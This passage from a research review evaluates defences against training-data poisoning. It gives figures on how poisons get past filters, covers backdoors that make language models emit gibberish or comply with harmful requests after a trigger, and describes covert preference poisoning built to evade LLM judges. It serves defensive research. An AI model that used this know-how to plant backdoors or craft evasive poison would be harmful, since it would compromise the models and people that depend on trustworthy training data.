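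SAGE, the filter that Han and colleagues propose, needs much less trusted data. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the defender starts with 22 verified images: two known poisons and two clean images from each of the ten classes. A separate network, trained on other images, computes a representation for every training example. SAGE then removes an example if it resembles the known poisons more than the known clean images, giving the closest matches the most weight.

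Against gradient matching, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average and removed fewer than 900 images in total. After retraining, the attack's success rate was at most 5%, compared with 75% to 100% without a defence. Accuracy fell from about 95% to 90%, a surprisingly large drop for so little lost data. Even so, the result shows that gradient-matching poisons can escape an outlier detector and still be easy to recognise once a defender has two examples.

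Getting those two examples may be the hard part. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisons of this general kind. They also assume that the known poisons resemble the unknown ones. They point out that an attacker could make the poisons more varied, which would probably weaken the attack somewhat, but they leave testing this to future work. Of these defenses against *Witches' Brew*, only the training method from the attack's creators has been tested against an adapted version of the attack.

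### When the defender knows the attack

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, gave the defender the advantage instead. They fine-tuned language models on about 52,000 prompts and answers that appeared only to teach brevity but also made the models favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. To measure the attack's success, they asked 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite religion" and counted how often the model named the chosen subject. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

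Some defenders knew only that the data might be poisoned. Others, called oracles, knew the subject and exactly how the attack worked. One of the 11 defences was a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. Two filtered examples by unusual word frequencies, two used a language model as a judge, and one had a language model rewrite every answer. Four looked for anomalies in numerical representations of the text, and the last was a classifier trained on real samples of the poison. The table gives the success rates for one of the models, GPT-4.1 Mini, after each defence.

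| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, oracle | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Language-model judge | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Language-model judge, oracle | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Rewriting every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
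| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Isolation forest | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

The word-frequency filters and the judges detected at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about the rate at which the basic versions flagged clean ones. Both basic versions caught every poisoned example in an older backdoor dataset, so poor filters alone don't explain the low detection rate. The classifier stopped the Stalin attack but none of the others. Rewriting cut the Reagan attack from 78% to 24%, a larger effect than the marginal one Draganov and colleagues describe. But the UK attack was more successful after rewriting than after random removal, so small differences in the table may be noise.

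Draganov and colleagues prepared the poison to get past a language-model judge, so this was an adaptive attack on the judges. The filters based on representations failed without any reported attempt to adapt the poison to them.

These datasets consisted entirely of poison, so the test was very different from one in which 99% of the data is clean. A filter that removes 6% of an all-poison dataset still leaves only poison. In separate experiments, the attack's success depended more on the share of poisoned examples than on their number. To stop the attack, a filter would have had to flag nearly everything, leaving the defender without a dataset. The results therefore apply most directly to someone who accepts a whole dataset from an untrusted supplier.

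Draganov and colleagues did not test whether human reviewers would notice anything wrong with the data. Questioning the trained model worked better than filtering in one case. A language-model judge found something suspicious in every evaluation of a model with the Reagan preference, compared with 30% of evaluations of an unpoisoned model. The judge was much less reliable when the preference appeared only in response to a trigger.

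## Are the attacks strong enough and the results comparable?

A filter can look effective only because the attack in the test was weak, and two filters can seem to differ only because they were tested with different datasets, networks or training methods. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues measured how much such choices affect poisoning attacks on image classifiers in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021). They tested no filters and call attacks that avoid detection "relatively unexplored". Their results show how often poisons work without a filter, which a tester needs to know before crediting a filter with stopping them.

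### How fragile the attacks were

Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced four attacks under conditions close to the original ones. Two of them, feature collision (the dog-and-fish attack) and convex polytope, are targeted triggerless attacks. Convex polytope uses several poisons whose latent representations surround the target's. The other two are backdoor attacks whose poisons keep their correct labels. The clean-label backdoor distorts images and then adds a small patch as the trigger. The hidden-trigger backdoor leaves the patch out of the training data but gives the poisons representations close to those of patched images.

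They then changed one condition at a time, with 100 trials per test. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Original conditions | SGD and augmentation | Unseen architecture | Perturbation bound of 8 | Flipped target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 51% | 4% | 7% | 7% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 19% | 16% | 80% | 40% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 1% | 86% | 10% | not tested |
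| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 11% | 2% | 59% | not tested |

The original experiments on feature collision and convex polytope trained models with Adam rather than stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method for image classifiers. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that models trained with SGD were harder to poison, but their figures support this only for convex polytope. With augmentation, that attack succeeded 37% of the time under Adam and 19% under SGD (an appendix table gives 12%). Feature collision succeeded 42% of the time under Adam, slightly less than under SGD, so augmentation and the rescaling of pixel values that came with it probably explain its lower success rate.

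In the "unseen architecture" test, the attacker prepared the poisons on one kind of network and the defender trained a different kind. The clean-label backdoor's original test already worked this way, so its rate is unchanged. In the "flipped target" test, the model classified a mirror image of the target photo. An attacker who wants a model to misclassify a particular car cannot know exactly how a camera will capture it, so an attack that fails on a mirror image has a serious weakness.

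Some of the original success also came from poisoned images that a person would notice. Feature collision set no fixed limit on pixel changes, and one reproduced poison made a photo of a cat unrecognisable.

More realistic conditions did not always weaken an attack. Three of the original tests had pre-trained and fine-tuned the network on overlapping data. When Schwarzschild and colleagues used separate datasets, the success rate of feature collision fell to 16%, but that of convex polytope rose to 100%. A tester therefore has to measure each attack's success rate without the filter, under conditions otherwise identical to those of the filter test.

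### Why the share of poisoned data is a poor budget

Papers usually give the poison budget as a share of the training data, but which attack looks stronger at a given share can depend on the size of the training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues held the budget at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 images to 50,000. Convex polytope's success rate fell from 100% with 500 images to 88% with 5,000 and 26% with 50,000, while the clean-label backdoor's rose from 6% to 10% and then to 92%.

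For some attacks, the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. They added documents meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 of these documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

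Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. But they tested only simple backdoors and did not check whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive later safety training. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

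If these numbers carry over to filtered data, removing 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents would still leave 250, enough for the attack to succeed. Larger datasets may also make poisoned documents harder to detect. The attacker needs no more of them, so they make up a smaller share of the data, and the guarantee for spectral signatures weakens as that share falls.

The number of poisons isn't comparable across all datasets either. The convex polytope attack became less successful as its poisons increased from 5 to 500, because the clean data increased too. Draganov and colleagues also found that the share of poisoned data mattered more than the number of poisons in their attack on language models. A test should report the number of poisons, the size of the dataset and, for filters that work class by class, the share of the affected class that is poisoned. In a dataset with 1,000 equally sized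 classes, poisoning a tenth of one class alters only 0.01% of the data.

Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names to see how many images an attacker might control. For each name, the largest source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results.

### A common test for attacks

Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a benchmark that tests every attack under the same conditions. It randomly selects the target images and the images to be altered, and uses the same selection for every attack. No pixel value may change by more than 8, and backdoor attacks may use any 5 × 5 pixel patch. Each result comes from 100 trials, except when models are trained from scratch on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, where each comes from 25.

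The benchmark has two kinds of training. In transfer learning, the defender keeps a network trained on other, clean data and trains only a new final layer. For CIFAR-10, the defender trains this layer on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. The attacker knows the network in one version of the test and must attack unseen architectures in the other. In from-scratch training, the defender trains the whole network on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, 500 of them poisoned. The from-scratch score is an average over three architectures, only one of which the attacker can access.

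The benchmark adds two attacks to the original four. One is bullseye polytope, a variant of convex polytope that aims to put the target's representation at the centre of the poisons' representations. The other is gradient matching, from *Witches' Brew*.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, transfer, known network | CIFAR-10, transfer, unseen networks | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
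| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% | 32% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% | 0% |

An appendix gives lower transfer figures for four of the attacks, such as 24% instead of 33% for convex polytope. In both sets of figures, bullseye polytope does much better than the other attacks when the attacker knows the network.

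When models were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, every attack except gradient matching succeeded less than 3% of the time. A low success rate for any of these five attacks in this setting is not evidence that a filter works, because the attacks rarely succeed even without one. An attack that is strong on one dataset can also fail on another. In undefended tests by Abad and colleagues, a backdoor attack called AdvDoor succeeded 99% of the time with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, but only 0.02% of the time on ImageNet.

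Gradient matching's 26% is also an average of very different results: 45% on ResNet-18 (which the attacker had access to), 25% on MobileNet-V2 and 8% on VGG11. In their own run of the benchmark, Geiping and colleagues raised the average to 41% by preparing the poisons on all three architectures. A low score may therefore reflect how little work the attacker put in as well as the limits of the method.

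The 45% success rate on ResNet-18 is half the 90% that Geiping and colleagues reported elsewhere for the same architecture and a 1% budget. The main difference is the perturbation bound, which was 8 in the benchmark and 16 in the other test. But the 90% came from only ten targets, with eight models trained for each, so the choice of targets may account for some of the gap. When two filters are tested at different bounds, a lower attack success rate should not count in favor of the filter tested at the smaller one.

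### How much of a difference is chance

Schwarzschild and colleagues report a standard error for each success rate, √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the observed rate and N the number of trials. For 92 successes in 100 trials, it is √(0.92 × 0.08/100) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points. The true rate is probably within two standard errors of the observed rate, between about 87% and 97%. With only ten trials, the number run for the hidden-trigger backdoor on CIFAR-10, the standard error at the same success rate would be 8.6 points.

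The difference between two measured rates is more uncertain than either rate alone. Suppose an attack succeeds in 45 of 100 trials without a filter and in 35 of 100 with one. The filter appears to lower the success rate by 10 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 6.9 points, so chance could easily explain the drop.

The formula also assumes the trials are independent. Training eight models against the same target gives less information than training one model against each of eight targets, because some targets are much easier to attack than others.

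### What an average hides

In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much attack success varies between targets. They ran gradient matching against 100 aeroplane photos from CIFAR-10, trying each of the nine wrong labels for every photo. They repeated each of these 900 attacks eight times with a 1% poisoning budget. The mean success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded every time and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time. The attacks that failed at least once had a mean success rate of 49%.

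An average can therefore make a filter look more useful than it is. If a filter stopped every attack that sometimes failed but none that always worked, the mean success rate would fall from 79% to 59%, even though most of the attacks would still work every time.

Xu and colleagues also tried to predict which targets are easy to attack. They trained 100 models on clean data and recorded how often the models classified each test image correctly during training. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 aeroplane photos that the models classified correctly most often, and 94% of the time on the 50 they classified correctly least often.

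Some of that gap may not be due to poisoning. Across all ten classes, the clean model already gave the attacker's label in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of target and label, so those attacks would have counted as successes without any poison. Xu and colleagues removed these cases from a later analysis but don't report doing so here. In their transfer-learning tests, however, they used only targets that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training, and bullseye polytope still succeeded on 95% of the easy targets but only 50% of the hard ones.

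The prediction is much less useful away from the extremes. For 200 randomly chosen aeroplane photos, its correlation with gradient matching's success was only −0.14. On TinyImageNet, the targets predicted to be easy were sometimes harder to poison than those predicted to be hard.

Xu and colleagues recommend judging attacks on the hardest targets, since an attack that works only on easy ones is weaker than its average suggests. They advise defenders to prioritize the easiest targets, for example by inspecting them manually. Easy targets are also the more demanding test of a filter, because an attacker who can choose among many targets will prefer them and may need fewer poisons to get past the filter. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, attacks on the easiest targets still succeeded 70% of the time after the poisoning budget was cut from 1% to 0.1%. The success rate over random targets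 is more relevant when the attacker has no choice, as with someone who needs a scanner to pass one particular suitcase. A good test would report success rates for both easy and random targets, after excluding those that a clean model already gets wrong.

### Adaptive tests that were too weak

Even an attack designed for a particular defence can be too weak to test it properly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defences against images altered at test time. All 13 had appeared at leading machine-learning conferences, and they were chosen to cover a range of ideas. The designers of almost all of them had run adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues got past every defence.

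A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Some testers also optimised their attacks for a quantity that did not track success, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed. The attacks that worked were usually simpler than the ones the designers had tried, and many targeted one or two essential parts of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive testing, because each defence needs its own attack.

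Their study did not cover poisoning, but the same mistakes are possible there and may take longer to correct. An attacker who alters a test image can check the result at once, but a poisoner has to train a new model first. In Xu and colleagues' gradient-matching experiments, that training took up to 1 hour and 40 minutes on CIFAR-10.

Adaptive tests of backdoor defences are fairly common, according to the count in Abad and colleagues' survey. Researchers considered an adaptive attacker for 58% of the defences, with 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that such tests are almost never done, but the count is better evidence because they recorded this for each paper. The count does not measure how strong the tests were.

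The survey is also inconsistent about datasets. According to its conclusion, 73% of defences used only CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but according to its introduction, over 73% used one of them, possibly alongside other datasets. The weaker claim is more plausible, since most of the papers used three datasets. About 20% used ImageNet.

### The same filter on different datasets

Abad and colleagues also ran defences themselves, including three data filters: spectral signatures, Incompatibility Clustering and Metasift, which is designed to pick out a clean subset of the data. The table gives average results with 1% of the training data poisoned.

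| Filter | CIFAR-100: attack success / clean accuracy | ImageNet: attack success / clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 63.5% / 57.9% | 84.6% / 16.0% |
| Incompatibility Clustering | 65.7% / 68.5% | did not finish |
| Metasift | 22.7% / 12.3% | 0.2% / 70.8% |

Without a defence, the attacks that worked had a mean success rate of about 74% on each dataset, averaged over several poison budgets. Models trained on clean data were about 80% accurate on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet. Metasift was therefore excellent on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 it removed much of the threat, but it was useless because the resulting model misclassified seven in eight images. Testing on only one dataset would have been badly misleading.

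The poor results for spectral signatures are partly due to how the testers set the budget. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. If an attacker gives all the poisons the same wrong label, a 1% budget adds 500 poisons to one class, so half of that class is poison. On ImageNet, the same budget would make the poisons outnumber the genuine images in that class by about ten to one. Spectral signatures looks for a small group of unusual examples, so it was unlikely to work under these conditions.

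The settings may also have been wrong. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that this probably made some defences look worse than they are. When they ran spectral signatures on ImageNet with no poison, the resulting model was 0.1% accurate, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. That points to a failure in the set-up, so the ImageNet result is poor evidence of how well the filter detects poison.
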